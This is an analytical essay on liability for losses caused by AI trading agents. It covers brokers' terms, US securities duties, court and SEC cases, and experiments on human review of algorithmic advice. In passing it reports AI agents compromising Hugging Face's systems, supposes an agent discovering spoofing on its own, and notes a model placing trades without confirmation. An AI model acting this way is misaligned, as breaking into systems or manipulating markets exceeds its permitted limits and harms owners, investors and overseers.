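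The comparison with surgery also favours the customer more than it first seems. Kiener describes a patient as giving up the right to complain about the operation's inherent risks if the surgeon meets professional standards. By analogy, the box covers the 10% loss in a bad year, because falling markets are an inherent risk of investing that the client knew about. It does not cover the flaw the firm kept secret. It covers the misread instruction only if the broker had told customers that such misreadings happen and had done what it reasonably could to prevent them.

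Consent also carries less weight when people do not understand what they are agreeing to. Matthias argues that operators accept responsibility by starting a machine because the manual has told them what it will do, but nobody can write such a manual for a trading agent. Investors are not good at filling in the missing information. In the experiment by Takayanagi and colleagues, clients thought that a chatbot with none of their answers understood their needs as well as one that had them. Customers who cannot notice a difference that large are unlikely to have weighed an agent's rarer faults. A firm also weakens its appeal to consent if it tells customers in its terms to monitor the agent but invites them in its advertising to let it trade overnight.

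Customers who know that they cannot judge a system can still decide how much money to expose to it. Giving an untried agent $500 is a reasonable bet, but giving it their retirement savings is reckless. Someone who risks their retirement savings this way is partly responsible for the size of the loss, and would be even without the box, because they chose to stake so much.

According to Kiener, people can take on answerability by declaring it, much as a promise creates an obligation because the person making it chooses to be bound. Only people involved in developing or using the system can do this, since an apology from a stranger would mean little to the victim. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby defend a similar idea in medicine. They want those involved to voluntarily accept some responsibility for the errors of opaque AI systems, even when they are not to blame.

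An investor gains little from making such a declaration. The explanation is owed to whoever lost the money, so customers who invest only for themselves would be promising to explain the loss to themselves. It makes more sense for the broker to make the declaration, because it has the records and can change the software. Kiener suggests that answerability could be a condition of holding certain positions. A broker that offered a trading agent would then have to explain any trade a customer disputed and say what it had done to prevent a repeat, whether or not it was at fault.

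## Who pays: contracts, duties and court cases

A broker that explains a disputed trade does not also have to pay for it. Who must pay under the law depends first on the contract the customer accepted, and American platforms have written theirs so that customers bear the losses from an agent's mistakes. Some legal duties apply despite these contracts, but few help customers recover money lost on a trade.

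### What the platforms' terms say

Each platform describes its own role narrowly and leaves the rest to the customer.

| Product | The firm's role, by its own description | What the customer bears |
|---|---|---|
| Robinhood Agentic Trading | Executes orders, does not supervise the agent | All risk of the agent's orders |
| Public's Agents | Interprets instructions and executes them | Checking the instructions, their suitability and every completed trade |
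| SoFi's Composer | Executes orders, recommends nothing | The final decision on every investment |
| Coinbase for Agents | Executes orders within limits that the customer sets | Reviewing and authorising every trade |
| Coinbase Advisor | Registered adviser that recommends investments | Deciding whether to follow the advice |
| Webull's MCP server | Executes orders | Verifying orders and monitoring positions |

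The Webull row relies on Finder, which compared the platforms' disclosures and found that Webull accepts no liability for losses from AI-directed decisions.

Robinhood is the most blunt about customers' responsibility. In its help page *Agentic Trading overview*, it tells customers that all investment decisions are theirs when an agent places the orders. It describes agents as other firms' products, which it "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit". That description fits less well now that Robinhood also offers agents inside its own app, but the page promoting them, *Put institutional power to work*, carries the same disclaimer.

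Public's *Agentic Brokerage Agreement* is much more detailed. The AI turns each instruction into a confirmation screen, which the customer has to check before activating the agent. Public cannot reverse a trade once it has gone through. A customer who thinks a trade departed from the instructions should email the company, but must also act at once to limit the loss, for instance by pausing the agent. Public takes no responsibility for trades triggered by bad data from an outside supplier.

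Public accepts no liability for damages connected with the AI's output, including the AI's interpretation of an instruction and the confirmation screen. For most other damages, it caps its liability at what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months. If a customer who pays $10 a month confirms the right order and then loses $5,000 because a software fault placed it ten times, the customer could recover at most $120 under the cap. The cap applies only as far as the law allows, so a court or arbitrator could set it aside. Customers also agree to cover Public's losses and legal costs from claims connected with their use of the service.

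Composer relies on the claim that it recommends nothing. Composer Securities' *Customer Relationship Summary (Form CRS)* (2025), filed before SoFi bought the firm, states that customers make the final decision on every purchase and sale. It also discloses that the firm has an incentive to encourage larger and more frequent trades because it earns money when customers trade. Yet in October 2025 Composer launched a feature that lets customers answer three questions about their preferences and get three ready-made strategies in under a minute. The company calls this an educational tool.

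Coinbase makes users of Coinbase for Agents solely responsible for reviewing and authorising trades, but its instructions describe errors from the company's own tests. Less capable models sometimes ordered the wrong product, such as ether priced in dollars instead of ether priced in a dollar-backed token. Claude asked for confirmation before placing an order, while ChatGPT placed it without asking.

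Coinbase's (2024) general terms for developer tools also require American and Canadian users to settle disputes individually, through arbitration or in a small claims court. If a faulty model cost 1,000 of these users $1,200 each, they could not bring a class action for the $1.2 million total, and few would hire a lawyer to recover $1,200.

### What SIPC insurance covers

A customer who sees "member SIPC" on a broker's website may think it means they are insured against this kind of loss. The Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC) is a non-profit body that protects customers when a brokerage fails and their assets are missing. It covers up to $500,000 per customer, including up to $250,000 for cash. According to Finder, it does not cover a fall in an investment's value or claims over bad advice.

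An earlier section described a customer whose agent spent $4,000 on shares in the wrong company, and the shares then fell by 30%. If the broker went bankrupt the next day and the shares were missing, SIPC would aim to restore the shares or their value, $2,800. It would not replace the other $1,200, because the customer lost that money on a trade the broker actually made. If the broker stayed solvent, SIPC would have no role.

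Cryptocurrency customers have even less protection. Coinbase notes that SIPC protection does not apply to digital assets, or to cash held with the part of the company that provides cryptocurrency services.

### Duties that survive a disclaimer

Section 29(a) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 voids any contract term that waives the Act's protections, and section 215(a) of the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 does the same for clients of advisers. The main question is therefore which duties the platform had in the first place, and that depends on what it did for the customer.

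**Best interest and suitability.** Under the SEC's Regulation Best Interest, in force since 2020, a broker that recommends a security or strategy to a retail customer must act in that customer's best interest. The broker must take reasonable care, disclose important facts and address its conflicts of interest. An older suitability rule from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's self-regulator, covers recommendations outside that regulation. It requires the broker to have a reasonable basis for thinking that a recommendation suits the customer. Neither duty applies when a broker only executes a customer's order, so the platforms have good reason to maintain that they don't make recommendations.

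Regulators look at the substance of a communication, so that insistence does not settle the matter. A communication is more likely to count as a recommendation if it reads as a call to act and if the firm tailored it to the customer. A broker has probably recommended nothing when a customer's own outside agent picks a stock, but that is much harder to argue when an agent the broker supplies reviews the customer's portfolio and proposes a purchase. Composer's three questions fall somewhere between these cases, because the answers shape the result but concern the customer's tastes rather than finances.

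**Fiduciary duty.** An investment adviser owes clients care and loyalty throughout the relationship. Coinbase Advisors' *Form CRS* (2026) accepts this duty but also says that clients bear sole responsibility for making the recommended investments. Both statements can be true, since clients bear the risk that careful and loyal advice turns out badly, but the second cannot excuse careless advice. The duty of loyalty also matters because the company charges no advisory fee and may instead share in the revenue of sister companies where clients trade. Its advertising describes the service as an adviser "you can trust", while the small print warns that it cannot replace the client's judgement.

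**Supervision.** Brokers must supervise their own business, including the automated parts. In *Webull AWC No 2021070581401* (2023), FINRA found that Webull had used a flawed automated system to approve customers for options trading between December 2019 and July 2021, and that its supervision of the system was also flawed. Webull settled without admitting or denying the findings and paid a $3 million fine, which also covered its handling of customer complaints. Webull could not blame anyone else because the software was its own. It is much less clear whether a broker must supervise an agent that belongs to the customer.

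According to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), American agency law treats a program as the instrument of the person using it. Under a uniform law that nearly every state has adopted, software can also bind its user to a contract that no human reviewed. If customers connect an outside agent, the orders it places therefore probably count as their own. A company should likewise be responsible for an agent it supplies. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that its website's chatbot was responsible for its own wrong answer about a discount. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812.

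Brokers may struggle to pass such costs on. Dickinson Wright reports that one large AI provider has rewritten its commercial terms to make business customers solely responsible for its AI's mistakes.

Most of these duties are more useful to regulators than to customers. In *Transamerica Mortgage Advisors v. Lewis* (1979), the US Supreme Court held that clients cannot sue for damages under the Advisers Act. They can ask a court to cancel the contract and refund what they paid for the advice, minus the value of anything they received, but they cannot recover investment losses this way. A client who paid no fee would therefore get almost nothing. The SEC has said that Regulation Best Interest creates no new right for customers to sue. Customers who want compensation usually have to claim fraud, or negligence or breach of contract under state law, and most brokerage customers have to do so in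 arbitration.

### The letter to the SEC and the withdrawn proposal

In June 2026 Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee asked the SEC how these duties apply to trading agents. The Office of Rep. Bill Foster (2026) published their letter, dated 23 June, which contains 13 questions and requested written answers by 31 July. Four of the questions bear directly on who pays:

- What obligations and liability do AI developers have when their agents trade for retail investors?
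- Does a customer's choice to use an outside agent reduce any of the broker's duties?
- When must an agent or its developer register as a broker or adviser?
- Must agents, or the people who provide them, act in the user's best interest?

The answer to the broker question would determine how much Robinhood's disclaimer protects it. If the SEC said that outside agents don't change a broker's duties, the broker would still have to keep proper records and seek the best available price for every order. But it would not have to pay for an outside agent's poor choice of stock, because the best-interest duty arises only when the broker makes a recommendation.

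It is also unclear who would count as the adviser for registration. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), an article by lawyers at Husch Blackwell, lists the agent's developer, the platform that deploys it and the company that licenses it to customers as possibilities. The lawyers expect that the SEC may decide this case by case through enforcement, followed by years of litigation.

Finder knew of no public SEC reply to the letter when it compared the platforms' terms that summer, and none appears to have been published since. In October, Jarvis (2026) reported that the director of the SEC's Investment Management Division had told advisers not to "wait for regulators to hold your hands" over AI, because guidance might be "too limited and too late". The director was not answering the letter, but the remarks gave little reason to expect detailed rules soon.

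The letter also urged the SEC to return to the issues behind its July 2023 proposed rule on conflicts of interest in predictive data analytics. The rule would have applied to brokers and advisers that used technology to predict, guide or direct investors' behaviour. These firms would have had to check whether the technology put their interests ahead of investors' and, if so, eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect. Disclosure alone would not have been enough. Industry groups objected that the rule defined the technology broadly enough to cover ordinary spreadsheets and calculators. The SEC, by then under new leadership, withdrew the proposal in June 2025 along with 13 others.

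If the rule had taken effect, it would have mattered most for platforms that earn more when their customers trade more, as Composer does. It would have done little for a customer whose agent misread an instruction, since a misreading is not a conflict of interest. It also addressed technology that the firm uses, so a broker could have argued that an outside agent belongs to the customer.

### Two disputes between private parties

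Few investors have gone to court over losses from automated trading. The best-known case is *Tyndaris v VWM*, in the English Commercial Court. Tyndaris, an investment manager, ran a trading system called K1, which scanned news and social media to gauge investors' mood and predict movements in American share futures. VWM, the investment company of the Hong Kong businessman Samathur Li Kin-kan, put money into an account that traded on K1's signals from late 2017. In February 2018 the account lost more than $20 million in a single day.

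VWM withdrew, and Tyndaris sued for about $3 million in unpaid fees. VWM counterclaimed for about $23 million, mainly for misrepresentation. It said Tyndaris had exaggerated what K1 could do and how well the firm had tested it. Tyndaris denied this and said it had never guaranteed a profit. The parties reportedly settled before trial, so the court never ruled on either claim.

VWM's choice of argument is more instructive than the result. To show that K1's trades were negligent, VWM would have needed to prove what a competent system would have done that day. It alleged misrepresentation instead, which required comparing a salesman's statements with the test records, something courts do routinely. A retail customer who had accepted a broker's terms and read its warnings would have more trouble finding such statements, though the broker's advertising might contain some.

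In *Quoine v B2C2*, decided in February 2020, Singapore's Court of Appeal considered whose knowledge counts when programs trade with each other. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and used its own program to post prices on it. On 19 April 2017 that program malfunctioned because Quoine had not updated part of its systems, and the exchange was left with almost no orders. B2C2, a trading firm, had programmed its software to fall back on a price of 10 bitcoin for one ether if it lacked market data. The going rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. Quoine's platform then forced some customers who were trading with borrowed money to buy ether at whatever price was on offer, and they bought about 309 ether from B2C2 for some 3,092 bitcoin, worth roughly $3.7 million at the time.

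Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued, relying on a contract term that made completed orders irreversible. Quoine argued that the buyers had been mistaken about the price and that B2C2 must have known it, which can undo a contract in both Singapore and England. But a program had made the trades for B2C2 while no one at the firm was watching, so no one there knew of the mistake at the time.

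The court held, by four judges to one, that it should look at what the programmer knew and intended from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. B2C2's programmer had set the extreme price as a precaution and had not expected anyone to accept it by mistake, so the trades stood and Quoine was liable for breach of contract. The courts left damages to be assessed later. Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. In his view, such a trader would have concluded that something had gone badly wrong.

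The majority could ask about the programmer because these programs were deterministic, always producing the same output from the same input. A trading agent built on a language model is harder to trace back to anyone's intentions. Its developer trained it months earlier to answer all sorts of requests, its owner typed a sentence or two, and perhaps neither thought about the trade. The Husch Blackwell lawyers see the same difficulty in American law on spoofing, the offence of placing orders with the intention of cancelling them before anyone can accept. If an agent discovers this tactic by itself, it is unclear who had that intention.

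*Quoine* is more encouraging for customers on another point, because the company whose system failed had to pay. It could not rely on a later, more protective warning on its website because the courts held that the warning was not part of the contract. American stock exchanges, though, can cancel trades at clearly erroneous prices, so they would probably cancel a trade at 250 times the market price before it led to a court case.

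### What the SEC has punished

Three SEC cases against firms that managed clients' money with software ended with much larger payments. All three firms settled, so no judge tested the findings.

AXA Rosenberg ran quantitative portfolios for more than a thousand clients. In April 2007 a coding error disabled part of the model that controlled risk. An employee found the error in June 2009. According to the SEC, a senior official told colleagues to keep quiet about it and not to fix it immediately, and the firm blamed its poor results on market volatility. The firm told clients only in April 2010, after learning of an upcoming SEC inspection. In February 2011 the group agreed to pay $217 million to the affected clients and a $25 million penalty. Later that year its co-founder, Barr Rosenberg, paid $2.5 million and accepted a lifetime ban from the securities industry.

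In June 2022 three Schwab companies agreed to pay $187 million over a robo-adviser that had not malfunctioned. The total included a $135 million penalty and about $52 million in profits and interest. Schwab advertised the service as free of advisory fees and put part of every portfolio in cash. Its affiliated bank lent out that cash and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients. The SEC found that between March 2015 and November 2018 Schwab told clients that a disciplined method determined how much cash they held, although its own data showed that under most market conditions the cash would lower their returns for the same risk.

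Staff at Two Sigma, a large quantitative investment firm, knew by March 2019 that employees could alter the settings of its trading models without proper checks, but the firm did not deal with the weakness until August 2023. In the meantime, a researcher made unauthorised changes to 14 models. The SEC found that these changes lowered the returns of some funds and accounts by about $165 million and raised those of others by more than $400 million. Two Sigma repaid the $165 million, and in January 2025 it agreed to pay $90 million in penalties in a case that also covered unrelated restrictions on whistleblowers.

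| Firm | What happened in the software | What the SEC objected to | Returned to clients, or profits surrendered | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AXA Rosenberg | A coding error disabled risk controls | Hiding the error | $217 million | $25 million |
| Schwab | It held cash, as designed | Misleading clients about the cash | $52 million | $135 million |
| Two Sigma | An employee altered the models | Leaving a known weakness in place | $165 million | $90 million |

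Two Sigma's clients as a group made more money with the unauthorised changes than they would have without them. The SEC punished the firm anyway, so the case cannot have depended on the size of the loss. Schwab's clients mostly made money too. In smaller cases, the SEC has not needed any loss. In March 2024 two advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 for claiming to use AI in ways they did not.

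In these cases, regulators have found it easier to punish firms for what they said, hid or failed to fix than for the losses themselves. One reason is that returns are weak evidence. Suppose a robo-adviser keeps 10% of a portfolio in cash earning 1% a year while the rest earns 6%. The portfolio then earns 5.5%, half a percentage point less than it would without the cash. Assume yearly returns have a standard deviation of 12 points. By the earlier formula for detecting hidden costs, it would take more than 2,000 years of returns to show that gap reliably, whereas Schwab's internal data showed it immediately.

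The public record probably exaggerates the pattern. The SEC chooses its cases and prefers those with incriminating emails. Customers who are compensated for plainly unsuitable advice often settle privately, which leaves no findings. All three firms were also advisers with fiduciary duties, whereas a broker that offers a trading agent will deny that it is one. But the rules against fraud also bind brokers. If a broker discovered that its agent was confusing companies with similar names and told customers that markets had been volatile, it would be in much the same position as AXA Rosenberg.

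Coinbase's published test results are a harder case. They show that weaker models sometimes order the wrong product, so nobody could easily accuse the company of hiding the problem, but they also prove that it knows. If such errors became costly and Coinbase left them unrepaired for years, a customer could cite the Two Sigma case, and Coinbase could reply that it had warned everyone and was not acting as the customer's adviser.

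### New liability laws

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault and expressly includes software and AI systems. People can claim for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data not used professionally. The directive does not cover purely financial losses, which its recitals list among the kinds of damage that should not trigger liability by themselves.

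When a portfolio falls in value because an agent bought the wrong shares, the investor has suffered that kind of loss. A possible exception is the deletion by an agent of the only copy of the key to a customer's cryptocurrency wallet. The customer could argue that the agent had destroyed data, though how a court would value that claim is uncertain. Otherwise, European investors have to rely on national contract and negligence law and on the EU's suitability rules for investment firms. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault easier to prove in claims over harm caused by AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

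American product liability law has a similar limit, because most states do not allow claims for financial loss alone. Dickinson Wright notes that a federal court in Florida allowed product claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies to go ahead in 2025, which suggests that courts may accept AI as a product. But that case concerned a death, not a purely financial loss.

US Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026, after OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Dickinson Wright, the bill would expose both the developers of agents and the businesses that run them to civil and criminal liability when the agents hack something.

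The bill would probably not cover ordinary investment losses, because an agent that buys the wrong shares through an account its owner connected has not broken into anything. It could matter to an investor if someone else's agent broke into their brokerage account and sold their holdings.

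## Does a human reviewer correct over-trust?

Contracts and laws on automated decisions often make a person responsible for monitoring the system. Robinhood's terms give that job to the customer, and Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee AI systems that the law classes as high-risk. These rules depend on the person noticing the system's errors and being willing and able to act on them. A reviewer who does so corrects other people's over-trust, but one who doesn't may make it worse, because everyone else believes that somebody has checked.

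### The case against oversight rules

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, bills, court rulings and guidance documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that a person must keep discretion over the decision, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these documents describe.

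A rule against "solely" automated decisions is the easiest to get around, since a person who signs everything technically complies. Giving the person real discretion often doesn't help, because people follow bad recommendations and overrule good ones. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges made the opposite mistake, regularly overruling algorithms that recommended releasing defendants before trial.

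The "meaningful" standard requires reviewers to understand the system and weigh its advice against everything else they know. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust an algorithm's recommendations more, even when the recommendations were wrong. Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it. Drawing on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 work on industrial automation, Green also points out that organisations adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes, which is harder than making the prediction themselves.

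Green also objects that oversight rules can legitimise flawed systems, because the promise of human review makes it easier to adopt a system that nobody would accept without it. The Austrian employment service, for example, praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers receive. When critics pointed out its limits, the service called it only a "second opinion" that staff would review.

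Green would keep people in these decisions but require agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that the proposed form of human review works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan.

Green wrote about governments but noted that much of the analysis applies elsewhere. Unlike police officers and judges, investors lose their own money if they miss an error, but this motivation does not help much if the error is hard to see. A reviewer of individual decisions also cannot fix a badly designed product. Someone checking Schwab's robo-adviser portfolios one at a time against the firm's own method would have found that each held the intended amount of cash.

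### Reasons for less pessimism

According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework that draws on law, psychology and computer science, the value of oversight depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them and whether the available interventions work. An approval screen can meet these conditions when a trading agent is about to buy shares in the wrong company, because the customer can read the name and cancel the order. If the agent's mistake is a poor forecast, the customer can still cancel but has no way to tell that the forecast is poor.

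Besides correcting errors, people can supply context and preferences that the system lacks. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites tests of several AI agents that work on computers, in which versions that let a person step in performed better than fully autonomous ones. The customer whose agent bought oil shares when asked to cut exposure to oil could catch the error without financial expertise, because only the customer knew what the instruction meant.

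Yet people can feel confident while supervising an agent badly. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study of 36 people overseeing an agent that wrote software. They felt confident, but they missed defects that produced no visible error because they ran generic checks instead of tests that would have exposed them. An investor makes a similar mistake by confirming that an order went through and the balance looks normal without checking whether two funds hold the same companies.

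Most of this evidence does not come from everyday use. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that research on overseeing AI consists mainly of controlled studies of artificial checking tasks and of conceptual arguments. That weakens Green's case somewhat, and the optimistic case too.

### Do people and AI do better together?

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled over 300 results from more than 100 experiments comparing people alone, AI alone and the two combined. On average, the combination scored 0.23 standard deviations below the better of the two alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average combination would fall at about the 41st percentile of scores for whichever was better alone.

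People and AI together did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, but adding a person made the results worse when the AI outperformed people. This fits the earlier calculation that, to improve accuracy, a reviewer of a 90% accurate system has to be more than nine times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a right one. Combinations also tended to lose accuracy in decision tasks and gain in content-creation tasks, according to the summary in *Confirmation bias* (2025).

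That meta-analysis covered experiments published from 2020 to 2023 and found no overall effect in either direction among those from 2022 and 2023. But *AutoAnalysis* (2026), which uses AI agents to find new experiments and add them to a running estimate, still finds a gap. As of October 2026, in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, humans working with AI performed 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the human or the AI alone. The margins of error of the 2024 and 2026 estimates overlap, so the gap has not necessarily widened.

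*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) attributes the 2024 result to the design of the experiments. Its re-analysis of the studies behind that result found that most gave participants little opportunity to learn, for example by not telling them whether their decisions had been right. Studies that gave this feedback had somewhat better results, though the difference is tentative. Such feedback may help investors less, because a profit or loss doesn't reliably show whether a decision was good.

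These averages are also an imperfect guide to whether a reviewer is worth having. They mostly measure how often people are right, but some financial mistakes cost far more than others. The comparison with "the better of the two" assumes that somebody knows which is better, and an investor often does not.

### Catching errors

Part of the disagreement about reviewers comes from asking one person to do several jobs. A reviewer may be there to catch errors, keep investors engaged with their own money, or give others someone to hold accountable. A reviewer can do one of these jobs well and the others badly, and the financial studies address different jobs.

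Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, tested how well professionals at one of Germany's largest savings banks catch errors. The bank was considering offering its customers personal loans as investments. The researchers trained a neural network on more than a million past loans to predict which borrowers would default, using seven facts such as income, occupation and interest rate. The network was right about 73% of the time on loans it had not been trained on.

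In September 2021, Yang and colleagues had 27 bankers each assess ten loans. For each loan, the bankers gave a risk rating and recommended whether to invest, then saw the AI's risk rating and could revise both answers. They were paid €10 for each correct recommendation in a small random sample. The bankers' recommendations matched those implied by the AI's ratings in about 59% of cases before they saw the ratings, and in 70% afterwards. Their final recommendations were three percentage points less accurate than the AI's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yang and colleagues conclude that giving bankers the final say did not compromise the advice.

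The bankers' changes did not improve the advice either. Out of 100 recommendations, the bankers departed from the AI on 30 and ended up with three fewer correct answers than the AI. Each recommendation was either to invest or not, so whenever a banker and the AI disagreed, one of them was right. The bankers must therefore have fixed about 13 or 14 of the AI's errors and introduced 16 or 17 of their own.

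The bankers were better than chance at choosing which AI recommendations to overturn, but not good enough to add value. If the AI was right on 70% of the loans, a person who overturned 30 recommendations at random would, on average, fix nine errors and introduce 21. Some regulators' guidance treats frequent disagreement with an algorithm as a sign of real oversight, and by that standard these bankers were active reviewers.

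The bankers' most common recommendation differed from the AI's on two of the ten loans that customers later saw. The bankers rejected a €5,000 loan to a care worker that the AI favoured, and favoured a €30,000 loan to an engineer that the AI rejected. Both borrowers repaid, so the bankers were wrong to reject the first loan but corrected the AI's mistake on the second. On a third loan, of €12,000, the bankers most often rated the risk "high" where the AI rated it "low", but they still most often recommended investing. That borrower defaulted.

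The conditions were favourable for the bankers, who formed their own view first, had money at stake and finished in about ten minutes. The experiment cannot show how well they would do after approving hundreds of recommendations in a day. With only 27 bankers, it also cannot rule out a modest loss of accuracy.

Ordinary investors can intervene more crudely, by switching the system off. Ge, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Robot Interaction*, studied this on a large Chinese peer-to-peer lending site, where individuals lend directly to strangers. In April 2015 the site introduced a free robo-adviser that chose loans to suit each lender's risk tolerance. Lenders could turn it on or off at any time. The researchers had the complete records of 4,374 lenders from January 2015 to June 2016.

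Lenders used the robo-adviser less after a month in which more of the loans it had chosen defaulted. They did not respond to its rate of return, although the site's monthly report showed both. The return was the more informative figure, because a portfolio of high-interest loans will always contain some defaults, but the defaults were more painful. The reaction was far smaller than the paper's text suggests. The regression estimates imply that doubling the number of defaults lowered the robo-adviser's share of a lender's bids by only about one percentage point.

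Lenders whose use of the robo-adviser varied more from month to month earned lower returns, whether they mostly increased or decreased their use. For an average lender with more than 350,000 yuan in loans, a 10% increase in this variation was associated with earning about 235 yuan less a year, or less than 0.1% of the amount lent. Ge and colleagues conclude that it seems better to let the algorithm do the work.

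The study by Ge and colleagues does not show that the robo-adviser chose better loans than people did, because lenders who used it for a larger share of their bids also earned lower returns in the same estimates. Nobody assigned lenders to change their usage, so those who often changed it may have earned less simply because they were worse investors. Ge and colleagues matched similar lenders to reduce this problem, but the two matched samples had only 134 and 59 people. The study does show that these lenders were not usefully catching errors, since they responded to bad outcomes without examining whether the robo-adviser had chosen badly.

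### Keeping the investor engaged

Bianchi and Brière (2024), in *Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions*, studied customers of a French robo-adviser who were saving through plans offered by their employers. From August 2017 the service asked savers about their finances, proposed a portfolio and set it up if they agreed. When a portfolio later drifted too far from its target, the service emailed the saver, who could accept or ignore the proposed correction.

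*Do robots make us better investors?* (2025), a Toulouse School of Economics interview with Milo Bianchi, describes a study of 38,000 investors, of whom 20,000 began signing up but declined the service and more than 18,000 subscribed. The paper itself counts 14,635 subscribers with 18,164 accounts. Marie Brière works for Amundi, the asset manager that supplied the account records.

Savers who subscribed increased their logins by about 0.28 a month relative to those who had declined, when the average was about one a month. They also rebalanced their portfolios more often in response to the service's proposals, but their other rebalancing did not change significantly.

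Savers rebalanced after about 44% of alerts, and followed the service's proposal in about 85% of those cases. Bianchi and Brière calculated what each saver would have earned if the service had made every correction automatically. On average, keeping control cost savers 0.025 percentage points of return a year according to the paper's introduction, and 0.054 according to a later section. On the average holding of about €35,000, that is between €9 and €19 a year.

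| Group, September 2017 to June 2021 | Average cumulative return |
|---|---|
| Subscribers, if every correction had been automatic | 12.85% |
| Subscribers, as they actually behaved | 12.61% |
| People who declined but already held a similar portfolio | 7.03% |

Individual results varied widely around the averages. Automatic corrections would have earned at least 4.1% more a year for the 1% of savers who lost most by keeping control, and at least 8.7% less for the 1% who gained most. Age, sex and wealth explained little of this variation. Market conditions mattered more, and savers acted on only 22.5% of alerts during the falls of late 2018 and early 2020, compared with 48% at other times. Keeping a portfolio's proportions constant means buying shares when their prices fall, which many savers evidently did not want to do.

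The gap between subscribers and non-subscribers is a less reliable finding than the small cost of keeping control, because people chose whether to subscribe, and those who did may have been about to take more interest in their savings anyway. Bianchi and Brière found similar results with several comparison groups, but these comparisons don't fully rule out that explanation.

The study is good evidence that a robo-adviser can leave investors in charge without costing them much. It does not show that investors corrected the software's mistakes, because the service's proposals followed a fixed target and the study did not identify wrong proposals for them to reject. Mostly, the software checked the investors, alerting them to their own neglect. Bianchi acknowledges in the interview that it is also unknown whether being more attentive made them better investors.

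Engagement can even make people worse at catching errors. The peer-to-peer lenders were engaged too, and adjusted their use of the robo-adviser in response to each month's defaults. The French savers received a specific proposal when they needed to act, whereas the lenders received a monthly list of results and had to interpret it themselves. This may explain why engagement looks helpful in one study and harmful in the other, although the studies also differ in country, product and type of investor.

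### Having somebody to hold accountable

A reviewer who never catches an error might still be useful to a client, because the reviewer has to explain the decision and can be sanctioned for approving it carelessly. None of the three financial studies tests this directly. The German bankers earned a bonus for accuracy, but no customer could question them after a loan defaulted.

In an online follow-up experiment, Yang and colleagues asked 87 people who was responsible for their investment decisions. Only 17% gave the adviser any of the responsibility. People advised by a banker using AI were about 14 percentage points more likely to do so than people advised by AI alone, but with so few participants, that difference could be due to chance.

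Green worries that the reviewer will take the blame for other people's choices. Police in Detroit arrested a man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the chief and the companies that supplied the system were more responsible than the detectives, who had not chosen it. The detectives were what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, though they could surely have investigated more carefully.

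When a broker makes customers review their own trading agents, this gives them nobody to hold accountable. The arrangement mainly protects the broker, which can point to the customer's duty to monitor. Accountability also does not always require a person to approve each decision. In the Webull case, FINRA penalised the firm itself for a flawed automated system and for failing to supervise it properly.

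### A banker's name raises trust without raising accuracy

The second stage of the savings-bank study examined how clients decide when they know that a person was involved. In autumn 2021, the researchers approached customers at two branches and analysed the decisions of 130 of them. Each customer had €100 to invest in each of ten real loans whose outcomes the researchers already knew. Customers decided once alone and again after receiving advice, and the researchers paid out one decision for at least a tenth of the customers.

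One group received the AI's advice. Another received the bankers' final advice and was told that a banker had worked with an AI. A third received the same advice as the second but was told only about the banker. The AI's recommendations and the bankers' were each right on seven of the ten loans.

Customers followed joint advice from a banker and an AI 15.5 percentage points more often than advice from the AI alone. The difference was 21.3 points for riskier loans and 9.4 points for safer ones, though the smaller difference could have been chance. On the four loans where both sources gave identical advice, customers followed it 79% of the time when it came from the banker and the AI, and 68% of the time when it came from the AI alone. Customers who thought the banker had worked alone followed the advice about as often as those who knew about the AI, so the idea of two advisers checking each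 other did not seem to be why customers followed the joint advice more often.

Some of the difference may come from how the researchers introduced the advisers. They told customers that the banker's pay gave no reason to mislead them, but gave no similar assurance about the AI. The online experiment described the advisers more similarly, gave everyone identical advice and told them it was right about 70% of the time. People still followed the banker with AI more, but the gap was 7.1 points.

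Yang and colleagues attribute the effect to emotional trust, meaning that people felt more secure and comfortable relying on a banker when they were unsure. Before participants learned who would advise them, they guessed that a banker alone would be right 65% of the time and an AI 69%. The evidence that beliefs about competence played no part is weaker, because participants answered the survey questions about those beliefs inconsistently.

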